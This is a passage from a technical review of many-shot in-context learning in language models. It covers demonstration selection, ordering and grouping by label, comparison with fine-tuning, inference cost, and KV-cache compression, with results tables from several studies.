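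The table gives accuracy in percent with the context window as full as the experiment allowed, which was 100 to 162 demonstrations for Llama-2 and 1,750 to 2,000 for Llama2-80k.

| Dataset | Llama-2, random | Llama-2, BM25 | Llama2-80k, random | Llama2-80k, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 80.5 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| TREC-fine | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| NLU | 76.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
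| Banking-77 | 56.4 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

The gap between retrieved and random demonstrations narrows because accuracy with random selection improves more as demonstrations are added. On Banking-77, Llama-2 reached 92.4% with 100 retrieved demonstrations, more than Llama2-80k reached with 1,750 random ones. In the longest prompts, retrieval still led by 2.6 to 5.0 points on Llama2-80k, and by 0.4 points (Clinic-150) to 6.8 points (TREC-fine) on Qwen2.5-7B. With 250 test items, the smallest of these leads could be noise, but retrieval led in all ten comparisons.

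Part of the convergence comes from the method, because BM25 adds random demonstrations once it has used every one that shares a word with the test item. A prompt that held the whole training set would leave nothing to choose. The choice of retriever also matters less in long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues tried BERTScore-Recall, which matches words by meaning. It did better than BM25 on TREC and worse on Banking-77 in short prompts, but the two performed nearly identically in long ones.

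Retrieval needs more labelled data than random selection does for a prompt of the same length. To find the best 100 demonstrations for each Banking-77 test item, retrieval searches all 10,003 labelled training examples, while random selection needs labels for only 100. Someone who has labelled just a few hundred examples therefore can't expect the scores in the BM25 columns.

### A few similar demonstrations may be enough

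Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 demonstrations. On TREC-fine, accuracy with the most similar demonstrations hardly changed after 50, while accuracy with random ones was still rising between 150 and 200. On three other datasets, which tested natural language inference, mathematics and tool use, random selection came close to the accuracy of similarity selection by 200 demonstrations.

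A third kind of prompt combined the 20 demonstrations most similar to the test item with a random set that stayed the same for every test item. On TREC-fine, this mixture performed as well as prompts made up entirely of similar demonstrations, so most of the benefit of retrieval seems to come from the first few matches. The mixture also lets the model reuse its processing of the random set.

On the tool-use dataset, similar demonstrations gave almost no improvement over an empty prompt, whereas random ones did help.

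### Selection in models with longer windows

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, conclude that careful selection brings little or no benefit in many-shot prompts. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets for translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. Besides random selection, they tried four methods:

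- taking the examples most similar to the test item
- taking a diverse set, with one example from the centre of each cluster of similar ones
- ordering examples from easy to hard
- using only hard examples

Each of the four methods was compared with random selection 54 times, once for each combination of model and dataset. Only 18 of the 216 results were significantly better than random at the 95% level, and about 11 such results would be expected by chance if no method made any difference.

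Classification is an exception to this pattern. It accounts for 13 of the 18 significant results but only 60 of the 216 comparisons, and chance would produce about three significant results in those 60. Diverse sets did best, winning six of 15 comparisons, and similar examples won three times. So selection still affects classification, though not reliably.

The effects are also mostly small. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on Banking-77, accuracy was 87.8% with random demonstrations and 88.6% with the best of the four methods. The largest gain on the five classification datasets was 4.8 points, on DialogRE. Picking the best of four methods after seeing the scores makes these gains look slightly larger than they are.

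Baek and colleagues think Bertsch and colleagues saw more benefit from retrieval because the models Bertsch and colleagues tested had shorter context windows. That is plausible, but a long window can also leave little to select, since two selection methods can differ less as the prompt comes closer to holding every available example. Both Gemini models accept at least a million tokens, far more than all of Banking-77's training data. A small difference at that point doesn't show that selection is useless when only a tenth of the data fits. Llama-2 scored 92.4% with 100 retrieved demonstrations, which is higher than Gemini's best score, although the prompts and test items differ.

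Selection can also help when every test item gets the same demonstrations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, looked for a small set that would teach a model the same things as the whole training set. Their method works as follows:

1. They put a few adjustable vectors in front of a small model's input and train only those vectors on the full training set.
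2. At the start and after each pass through the data, they record each example's gradient, which is the change that the example alone would make to the vectors.
3. They add demonstrations one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the set's average gradient closest to the average over all the training data.
4. They try up to 32 swaps to bring the two averages closer still.

The chosen sets beat random ones by an average of 4% on Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and by about 2% on five closed models. The averages cover nine datasets and prompts of 4 to 128 demonstrations. None of the nine is among the five datasets considered here, and only four of the nine involve classification. It is not known whether the advantage would hold with a thousand demonstrations.

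### Random order

Order has a large effect when there are only a few demonstrations. In *OptiSeq* (2025), rearranging three examples changed classification accuracy by about 17 points. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of order and choice using ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the demonstrations changed. For GPT-5-nano, the newest model in the study, order had the larger effect (2.3 points against 2.0).

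Li and colleagues could find a near-optimal order of demonstrations by testing up to 128 orders on about 250 extra labelled examples. With a long context window, it may be simpler to put those extra examples in the prompt as demonstrations.

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether order matters less in long prompts by reshuffling the same demonstrations three times and counting the predictions that changed. On every dataset, fewer than half as many predictions changed with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. This measure is stricter than accuracy because changes can cancel out. If 20 of 250 predictions change, with eight becoming right, six becoming wrong and six moving from one wrong label to another, then 8% have changed but accuracy has risen by only 0.8 points.

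Ordering the demonstrations deliberately made no clear difference to accuracy either. Baek and colleagues placed the examples most similar to the test item at the start of the prompt, at the end, or at random positions. Average classification accuracy was 53.4%, 53.9% and 53.9% respectively, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points. When Bertsch and colleagues shuffled their retrieved demonstrations instead of ordering them by relevance, accuracy didn't change significantly on any dataset. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, accuracy on classification tasks also varied little across five random orders, whereas on reasoning tasks the variation grew with the number of demonstrations.

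Upasani and colleagues attribute the 2 to 3% variation in their Banking-77 accuracy to order. But according to the paper's appendix, the repeated runs changed the demonstrations as well as their order, so order alone may account for less. The size of the variation also depends on the model and the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across Baek and colleagues' ten runs with random demonstrations on the same dataset.

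### Grouping by label

Grouping the demonstrations by label lowers accuracy far more. Bertsch and colleagues tested this with Llama2-32k on Clinic-150. With few demonstrations, sorting by label had very little effect because most labels had at most one example. The loss grew as demonstrations were added. At 1,169 demonstrations, sorting lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, from 84.4% to about 59%, which is slightly below what Llama-2 reached with only 145 random demonstrations.

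*Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* reports a similar test, scored by F1, on the relation-extraction dataset TacRED. The prompts held three examples of each of 41 labels, or 123 demonstrations in about 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Scattered | Grouped by label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.5 | 59.2 | −20.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.6 | 57.3 | −22.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.6 | 5.1 | −46.5 |
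| Qwen1.5-7B | 45.2 | 33.0 | −12.2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 38.9 | 35.6 | −3.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 15.5 | 4.8 | −10.7 |

With only three examples per label, the two strongest models lost more than 20 points, so the problem isn't limited to very long prompts or small models. ChatGLM3-6B lost very little, so a large drop isn't inevitable. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026.

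### Why shuffling is harmless and grouping is not

A test that compares random shuffles of a long prompt can't reveal what grouping demonstrations by label does, because the shuffles all resemble one another and will practically never come close to a grouped order. The Clinic-150 prompt with 1,169 demonstrations, for example, has 1,168 pairs of neighbours. If its 151 labels are about equally common, a random order gives both neighbours the same label in about eight pairs, while sorting by label does so in about 1,018.

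Suppose a model gives more weight to demonstrations near the end of the prompt, with the weight rising steadily from 1 for the earliest demonstration to 3 for the last. In a random order with one example per label, a label's weight typically differs from the average of 2 by about 29%. With ten examples per label, some fall early and some late, so the typical difference in a label's average weight shrinks to 9%. The model is just as biased towards the end, but the bias now affects all labels about equally. Grouping the demonstrations by label prevents this averaging, so the last label gets about three times the weight of the first, however many examples each has.

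This explanation fits Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B, which could handle only the labels near the end of the grouped TacRED prompt. It fits GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro less well, because their accuracy fell for labels at every position.

For those two models, the cause may be which examples appear near each other in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a demonstration becomes more useful when the model processes it near examples with other labels, and that this works only over short distances. Any random order puts such examples nearby, so the choice of random order hardly matters. In a prompt grouped by label, most demonstrations have only examples of their own label nearby. Xiao and colleagues' finding that accuracy on Banking-77 fell by 12 points when blocks contained similar demonstrations is consistent with this. Neither explanation has been tested directly on these models,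 and both effects could occur in the same model.

### Similar demonstrations that did worse than random ones

Upasani and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the other evidence on choosing demonstrations. Using Banking-77 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they drew demonstrations either equally from each label or from the whole training set regardless of label. In both cases, they chose demonstrations either at random or by similarity to the test item.

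In short prompts, choosing demonstrations by their similarity to the test item worked best. The 77 most similar gave the highest accuracy, and the most similar one from each label gave 83.4%. Raising that to 70 per label, or 5,390 in total, lowered accuracy to 67.4%. Random draws from the whole training set reached 82.3% at that size and were still improving. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, however, retrieval stayed ahead of random selection even in the longest prompts.

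Upasani and colleagues attribute the fall to redundancy. They argue that similar demonstrations repeat one another and that requiring equal numbers from each label adds many with little information, while random draws from the whole training set stay diverse.

But a prompt with 5,390 demonstrations contains 54% of the training set. Two random selections of that size would share about 2,900 demonstrations, which limits how much the choice can matter.

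Redundancy is even harder to reconcile with the results of their fourth method, which drew the same number of demonstrations at random from each label. This method did worse than similarity within each label at every prompt size, so its accuracy with 5,390 demonstrations was below 67.4%, at least 15 points lower than with random draws from the whole training set. Yet both random methods average 70 examples per label at that size and differ only in how much the number varies between labels, so their samples should be about equally diverse.

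A difference in the order of demonstrations could explain the gap. A program that collects 70 examples for one label, then 70 for the next, produces a prompt grouped by label unless it shuffles the result. Selection within each label did well with one example per label, where such grouping is impossible. The paper doesn't report how the prompts for the four methods were ordered, so this explanation is a conjecture.

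The main experiment in Upasani and colleagues' paper offers some evidence that including equal numbers of demonstrations from each label does no harm if they are shuffled. The paper describes the prompts as containing a fixed number of demonstrations per class, in random orders, and accuracy rose as the prompts got longer. But it also uses "shots per class" for draws that ignored the labels, so it is unclear whether these prompts were balanced.

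The method that took the most similar demonstrations from the whole training set also lost accuracy as prompts grew, but grouping is a weaker explanation for that loss. Ranking by similarity only partly groups examples of the same intent, and Bertsch and colleagues found no harm from ranked prompts of up to 2,000 demonstrations. Rerunning all four kinds of prompt with the demonstrations shuffled would show how much of each drop in accuracy comes from their order and how much from which ones were chosen.

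## How does it compare with fine-tuning on the same examples, and what does it cost?

Fine-tuning uses the labelled examples to train the model instead of putting them in its prompt. The model predicts a label for each example, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. Afterwards the prompt contains only the test item, so each query takes little compute, but every task needs its own training run.

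Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here W is an original d × d matrix, B is d × r, A is r × d, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Llama-2-7B has d = 4,096. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

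### Fine-tuning Llama-2

Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on samples of different sizes, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They gave the model a classification head, a final layer that outputs one score per label, so it could not produce invalid labels. With only a few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never beat the longest prompts, even when trained on more examples than fit in a prompt. Full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in a prompt gave the highest accuracy on most datasets. But on Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

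Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a classifier with many labels needs more training data. Their classification head may add to the problem, because they initialised each label's score from only the first token of its name. Banking-77 intents that begin with "top up" therefore start out identical, whereas a prompt shows the model their full names.

The comparison favours fine-tuning because it uses the fine-tuned model's best test-set accuracy from 30 measurements, one after each pass through the training data. If the 30 versions of the model were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat the average by about two standard errors, or four points on 250 items. The real advantage is probably smaller, because successive versions make many of the same mistakes. This bias makes prompting's wins more convincing and small wins for fine-tuning less convincing.

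Other choices may have lowered fine-tuning's accuracy. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the LoRA settings only on Banking-77, so other settings might have worked better on Clinic-150. They also did not test T-Few, a method designed for fine-tuning on little data.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Xiao and colleagues repeated the LoRA comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same training settings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

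| Dataset | Examples in the prompt | Prompting | LoRA, same number of examples | LoRA, whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 3,150 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| TREC-fine | 3,000 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| NLU | 3,450 | 89 | 82 | 87 |
| Banking-77 | 2,400 | 91 | 81 | 91 |
| Clinic-150 | 3,000 | 92 | 74 | 89 |

LoRA needed about four times as many labelled examples to match the prompt on Banking-77, and it was still three points behind on Clinic-150 with five times as many. Fine-tuning can do better than this, however. The much smaller BERT model that Casanueva and colleagues trained on all of Banking-77 reached 93.7%.

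Small models can also do well with less data. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) tested SetFit, which fine-tunes a model that turns sentences into vectors. With ten Banking-77 examples per label, or 770 examples, SetFit reached 80.1%. Llama2-80k reached at least 83.7% with 750 random demonstrations. The two were tested on different items, but the gap is small given that SetFit is far cheaper.

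The same study compared prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct against SetFit and LoRA on TREC and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Prompting's advantage was mostly at three or fewer examples per label. This fits the Llama-2 results, where fine-tuning did worst on datasets with many labels.

On other kinds of task, fine-tuning can overtake prompting with far fewer examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compares the two on 23 difficult language and reasoning tasks. It also tests a combination, where the model is fine-tuned on prompts that contain demonstrations and is given demonstrations again at test time. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two Gemma-2 models.

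| Model | Labelled examples | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 9 billion weights | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27 billion weights | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 27 billion weights | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

This comparison avoids the test-set problem because the researchers had the model predict each new example before training on it, and kept the training settings that gave the best predictions. Fine-tuning was more accurate with 150 examples because it improved while prompting did not. On Banking-77, where prompting keeps improving over many more examples, LoRA was still less accurate than prompting with 2,400.

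### The cost of 10,000 queries

A thousand Banking-77 demonstrations take about 27,000 tokens. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customer queries to classify, and each adds 25 tokens. The next table shows how many tokens the model processes and how many pairs of tokens each attention head compares.

| Method | Tokens processed | Token pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Process the whole prompt again for every query | 270 million | 3.7 trillion |
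| Process the demonstrations once and store the result | 277,000 | 7.1 billion |
| Fine-tuned model without demonstrations | 250,000 | 3 million |

Storing the demonstrations' keys and values avoids 99.9% of the token processing. The model then processes only about 10% more tokens than a fine-tuned model. But it still compares every new token with all 27,000 stored ones, because any demonstration may be relevant to the query. According to Golchin and colleagues, storing the keys and values reduces the computation per query from n² to ct + t², where n is the length of the whole prompt, c the number of stored tokens and t the number of new ones.

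Caching the processed examples also takes memory. Llama-3.1-8B needs 0.125 MiB per token, according to Xiao and colleagues, so 27,000 tokens take about 3.4 GB. A LoRA adapter for the same model takes 0.01 GB. With hundreds of tasks, recomputing the cache when a task comes up may be more efficient than storing a cache for every task.

Xiao and colleagues measured speed on a single GPU, one query at a time, with prompts of up to 30,000 tokens (800 demonstrations on Banking-77). The total times below are calculated from their measurements and include setup.

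| Method | Llama-2-7B, queries per second | Time for 10,000 | Llama-3.1-8B, queries per second | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New retrieved prompt for each query | 0.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.3 | 2.1 hours |
| One stored random prompt | 1.5 | 1.9 hours | 11.6 | 15 minutes |
| LoRA | 6.6 | over 45 minutes | 15.8 | over 30 minutes |

The retrieved prompts contained 30% of the available demonstrations. If processing time is proportional to prompt length, reprocessing all the demonstrations for every query would take Llama-3.1 about seven hours.

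LoRA needs more than 20 minutes of training, while storing a prompt takes about ten seconds. LoRA's faster queries make up for the longer setup after roughly 2,300 queries on Llama-2, but only after at least 52,000 on Llama-3.1. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of this difference to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values, so the model has less stored data to read.

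Bertsch and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when the cost per query must be low. However, running one general model with different prompts can cost less than running a separate fine-tuned model for each task.

### Retrieval with stored demonstrations

Because retrieval selects different demonstrations for each query, the model can't simply reuse a stored prompt. A demonstration's keys and values depend on the text before it, so if the first demonstration changes, the model has to process all the later ones again.

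Golchin and colleagues tested a mixture of random and similar demonstrations that avoids most of this work, because only the 20 similar ones change from query to query. In the banking example, those 20 would add about 550 tokens. Each query would require about 15.6 million comparisons, which is 23 times as many as with the stored prompt alone but 1/23 as many as with an entirely new prompt.

Xiao and colleagues instead store every demonstration and choose among the stored ones. Their method, Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention, works in three steps:

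1. The model processes the demonstrations in blocks of 50, using block attention, and stores the keys and values.
2. For each query, BM25 picks the most relevant 30% of the blocks. The first block is always among them.
3. The query attends only to the chosen blocks.

With 90,000 tokens of demonstrations on Llama-3.1, this reduced accuracy by at most two points on any of the five datasets compared with attending to everything. On Llama-2 with 30,000 tokens, the largest loss was six points, on Clinic-150. Speed more than doubled on Llama-2, to 3.4 queries per second, but rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 on Llama-3.1.

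Adding demonstrations takes little compute with this method, because each new block attends only to the first block and the two just before it. The method doesn't save memory, since any block may be relevant to a later query. Rearranging the chosen blocks from least to most relevant left Llama-2's average accuracy almost unchanged, but reversing their original order lowered its accuracy on Banking-77 from 80.7% to 73.7%.

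### Compressing the demonstrations

In *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*, Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) replace the demonstrations with a shorter set of learned vectors to save memory as well as time. One copy of the model reads the demonstrations. A second copy processes a fixed number of "memory tokens", which gather information from the first copy at every layer. The model that answers the queries stays unchanged and attends to the memory tokens instead of the demonstrations.

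The next table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B. HWU64 is the version of NLU with 64 intents.

| Prompt | Tokens | TREC | TREC-fine | HWU64 | Banking-77 | Clinic-150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 6,000 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 87.1 |
| Fewer demonstrations | 768 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 54.1 | 69.8 |
| Compressed demonstrations | 768 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 75.4 | 82.4 |

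On Banking-77, 768 tokens hold about 28 ordinary demonstrations, while 6,000 hold about 220. Compression recovered 21 of the 29 accuracy points lost by using the shorter prompt. It worked less reliably on the smaller Gemma2-2B. When Khatri and colleagues compressed 3,000 tokens to 1,000 on HWU64, accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 65.0% when they used fewer demonstrations instead.

Training the compressor takes a lot of compute. Each of its two training phases used about 80 billion tokens, and the whole process took more than a day on 512 specialised chips. But the training text was general, so one compressor can serve many tasks. The experiments stopped at 6,000 tokens, so it is unclear how much accuracy a prompt with thousands of demonstrations would lose when compressed.

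### Discarding most of the stored prompt

*Learning how to Forget* takes a different approach and discards stored tokens while the model is still reading. The memory has room for 32,768 tokens of a 128,000-token prompt. A rule called H2O decides what to keep by adding up the attention that each token has received from later ones:

score of token j = Σₛ mₛⱼ

Here mₛⱼ is the attention weight that a later token s gives to token j. When the memory is full, new tokens replace the ones with the lowest scores. One variant divides the score by the time a token has spent in memory, so older tokens don't have an automatic advantage.

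The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on many-shot prompts from each dataset, either with full attention or with the discarding rule in place. The labels were numbers, as in HELMET. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 test items per dataset, using the H2O variant that adjusts for time.

| Training | At test time | TREC | TREC-fine | NLU | Banking-77 | Clinic-150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
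| Full attention | Full attention | 94.6 | 85.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| H2O | H2O | 96.0 | 90.6 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 97.8 |
| Full attention | H2O | 33.4 | 13.2 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| None | H2O | 19.8 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 |

A model trained with H2O did about as well with a quarter of the memory as the other model did with full attention. The model in the third row often kept writing after its answer and produced many numbers, and the scoring took the most frequent one, so its very low scores don't mean that the useful demonstrations were gone.

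The good scores don't show that H2O picks the right demonstrations, either. Each model had trained on 1,000 to 2,600 prompts from the same dataset, so it could have learned to tell the categories apart and needed the demonstrations only to match each category to its number. A much simpler rule, which keeps the start of the prompt and the most recent tokens, reached 91.6% on Banking-77 after the same kind of training. Its memory would hold roughly 1,200 demonstrations, or about 15 per label.

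H2O saves memory but not necessarily time. Because the model must select what to discard as it goes, it processes the prompt in successive chunks. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, a 128,000-token prompt takes 97 steps. Chunks of 8,192 tokens reduce this to 13 with little change in accuracy. The fastest attention software doesn't output the attention totals that H2O needs, so the researchers had to write their own software.

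Discarding most of the stored prompt reduces accuracy less on many-shot classification than on tasks that require finding one particular item. In *RefineKV* (2026), a model averaged 77% on HELMET's five many-shot datasets, both with the full stored prompt and when SnapKV kept only 10% of it. With a cruder method that also kept 10%, the model averaged 75% on these datasets, but its average on the recall tasks fell from 92% to 10%. The dataset scores move in steps of five points, which suggests that each dataset had only about 20 test items, too few to rule out a moderate loss.

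*DashAttention* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an eight-billion-parameter model adapted to three kinds of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the prompt. Accuracy on NLU was 75 to 78% with sparse attention, compared with 77% with full attention. Accuracy at retrieving one value from a long dictionary fell from 96% with full attention to between 25% and 91% with sparse attention.

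*RRAttention* (2026) also finds that different attention methods all score about 84 to 85% on many-shot tasks at 128,000 tokens. It suggests that attention on these tasks is concentrated in a few places, which makes it easier to approximate. But a prompt of that length holds more than 4,000 Banking-77 demonstrations, and accuracy levels off with far fewer. A method could therefore lose most of the demonstrations at random and still score well. It would have to beat an ordinary prompt cut to the same size, as the compressed prompts did on Mistral-7B, to show that it keeps the useful ones.

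## What does the pattern show about how models use long inputs?

An accuracy curve that is still rising at 64,000 tokens shows only that some of the later demonstrations improved some answers. It doesn't prove that the model understands its whole prompt. Researchers disagree about how much more they can learn from many-shot classification.

### Does a many-label task force a model to read everything?

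*Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* calls many-label classification "an ideal testbed" for long-context ability because the labels are spread over the whole input. In a prompt with 174 labels, the model has to scan all of it to learn which answers are possible, whereas in an ordinary retrieval test the answer is in one place and the model can ignore the rest.

The argument shows only that a model must search the whole prompt, which it could do without using all of it. In the shortest Banking-77 prompt in that benchmark, exactly one of the 77 demonstrations has the test item's label. A model that found this one and ignored the other 76 could still answer correctly. It would have to compare the test item with every demonstration, just as it would have to search a whole text to find one hidden sentence.

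Zou and colleagues reply that classification mostly measures whether a model can find and use examples similar to the input. Two large models did almost as well with only the most similar tenth of the demonstrations as with all of them, so most of a long prompt can be removed if the most similar demonstrations remain. This still differs from finding a hidden sentence, because the model has to learn from the examples it finds.

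The two sides agree that the model has to search the prompt, but disagree about whether it also has to combine what it finds. The reply doesn't fully settle this, because a tenth of a 64,000-token prompt still contains hundreds of demonstrations.

### Copying an answer that is already in the prompt

The copying test by Bertsch and colleagues measures the simplest form of search, because the prompt already contains each test item with its correct label. A model that made full use of its prompt would score 100%. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over Banking-77 and Clinic-150.

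| Demonstrations | Llama-2 | Llama2-32k | Llama2-80k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| 25 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| 50 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| 200 | – | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| 250 | – | 98.9 | 97.9 |

With 50 or more demonstrations, all three models got about 1–2% of items wrong, whereas nearly all the fine-tuned models in the same study fitted their training data perfectly.

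The scores for a single demonstration are less reliable, because each run has only one test item per dataset. If there were ten runs on each dataset, as in the main experiment, 80% would be 16 correct answers out of 20. The errors are still informative, because no other demonstration was competing for attention. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that more demonstrations improve accuracy by making the task clearer. One text-label pair may not make it clear that the model should repeat the label.

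The remaining errors in longer prompts could come from similar demonstrations with other labels, though this is untested. Such errors would occasionally occur if the model weighs several similar examples, but never if it copies only the exact match. They would be more likely on Banking-77, which contains many near-identical queries with conflicting labels.

Failure to read the prompt accounts for only a small part of the errors on new items. With 250 random demonstrations, Llama2-80k was less than 85% accurate on both datasets, so it made at least seven times as many errors on new items as on items copied from the prompt. Most of its errors on new items must arise because the prompt contains no exact match and the model has to choose among imperfect ones. However, 250 demonstrations take only about 6,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how well models copy from the much longer prompts in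 which some of them lose accuracy.

### Tasks on which similar examples don't help

Zou and colleagues built the second half of their benchmark from 11 all-sample tasks, on which the most similar demonstrations help no more than the others. The tasks include solving mathematics problems, summarising news articles, answering science questions with explanations, sorting words and completing sequences of brackets.

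More demonstrations helped much less on tasks other than classification. Summaries improved only gradually. Results on translation and a set of school science questions improved little, while results on other science questions and on symbolic puzzles rose for some models and fell for others. Results in mathematics improved only when the model was strong and the demonstrations included step-by-step solutions.

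The next table compares the two halves of the benchmark. Each figure is the change in a model's average score, in points, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Similar-sample tasks, 1k to 16k tokens | Similar-sample tasks, 16k to 64k | All-sample tasks, 1k to 16k | All-sample tasks, 16k to 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | +32.0 | +8.6 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +34.1 | +4.4 | +2.5 | −0.7 |
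| Llama-3.1-70B | +34.4 | +5.4 | +3.1 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | +32.7 | +4.0 | +6.0 | −8.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | +37.0 | +4.1 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Mistral-Large | +28.0 | +0.7 | −0.6 | −10.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +31.9 | −1.8 | −5.2 | −2.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | +23.3 | +3.3 | −3.4 | −2.1 |
| Phi-3-Medium | +26.6 | +2.3 | −4.7 | −0.5 |

Between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, eight of the nine models improved on the similar-sample tasks, while all nine got worse on the all-sample tasks. Some of the drops are small enough to be noise, but their direction is consistent. So a model whose classification accuracy rises with input length won't necessarily handle the same length well on other tasks.

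The falls in accuracy are harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues take them as a sign that models struggle to understand the prompt as a whole. But a task also counts as all-sample if none of the demonstrations makes much difference. Scores on some all-sample tasks were about the same when the researchers filled prompts with repeated demonstrations instead of new ones. On those tasks, a model has little to gain from combining the examples, so a falling score shows only that extra text interferes with the task.

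The errors also look more like a general loss of ability than a failure to learn from examples. On symbolic puzzles, Llama-3.1-70B began failing the hardest problems at shorter prompt lengths than the easy ones. When summarizing at 128,000 tokens, it added details and wrote more than the single sentence requested, while Qwen2-72B still wrote only one. Classification is less prone to such failures because its answers are only a few words long.

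### Worked solutions help reasoning models

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compares how ordinary instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, respond to demonstrations that contain worked solutions. Adding worked solutions to mathematics prompts made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate in some cases, so large models don't always benefit. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, improved consistently, and the smaller Qwen3 models improved almost continuously up to 128 demonstrations.

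Qwen3 can answer with or without these intermediate steps, which allows a comparison within the same model. The table gives accuracy in percent with 128 demonstrations.

| Model | Reasoning steps | Geometry | Number theory | Detective stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | on | 73.1 | 91.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 65.8 | 88.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 67.0 | 84.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 62.6 | 79.8 | 66.9 |

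The paper concludes that a model needs intermediate reasoning to benefit from many worked solutions. The table alone can't show this, because reasoning usually improves mathematics scores even without demonstrations. Testing the claim would require comparing how much scores improve with and without reasoning as demonstrations are added. The detective-story scores are consistent with a test of 154 questions. If that was the test's size, the smaller model's 2.6-point difference is only four questions.

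Another result is more direct evidence of learning from the prompt. When the number of geometry demonstrations rose from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.1%, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. The paper suggests that the model had learned the procedures from the demonstrations and no longer had to work them out for each problem.

When the demonstrations are worked solutions, their order matters more as their number grows, unlike in many-shot classification. One way to choose an order is to represent each demonstration as a point in space and find the path through the points that bends least. With 64 demonstrations, this raised accuracy on one mathematics task by up to 5.4 percentage points.

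The researchers see these results as a sign that the model learns from the solutions in sequence, as a student learns from a course. The gain from a smoother order supports this, but the growing sensitivity to order could also mean that long prompts make the model's reasoning less stable. Under either explanation, results stay steady when demonstrations are reordered in many-shot classification, but not with all long prompts.

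### Do classification scores predict other long-context abilities?

HELMET allows a broader comparison because it tests the same models on seven kinds of long-context task. Yen and colleagues compared the rankings of 35 instruction-tuned models at 128,000 tokens using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two kinds of task. The formula is exact when there are no ties. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means that knowing one does not help predict the other. Yen and colleagues found that many-shot classification and writing answers with citations correlate poorly with the other categories.

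The correlations below are estimates calculated from the scores of the 22 models in HELMET's main results, so they will differ somewhat from the values for all 35 models. The paper does not report these estimates.

| Task | Correlation with many-shot classification |
|---|---|
| Recall of a particular item | 0.23 |
| Questions about long documents | −0.02 |
| Questions answered from retrieved passages | −0.08 |
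| Ranking passages by relevance | −0.10 |
| Answers with citations | −0.16 |
| Summarisation | −0.26 |

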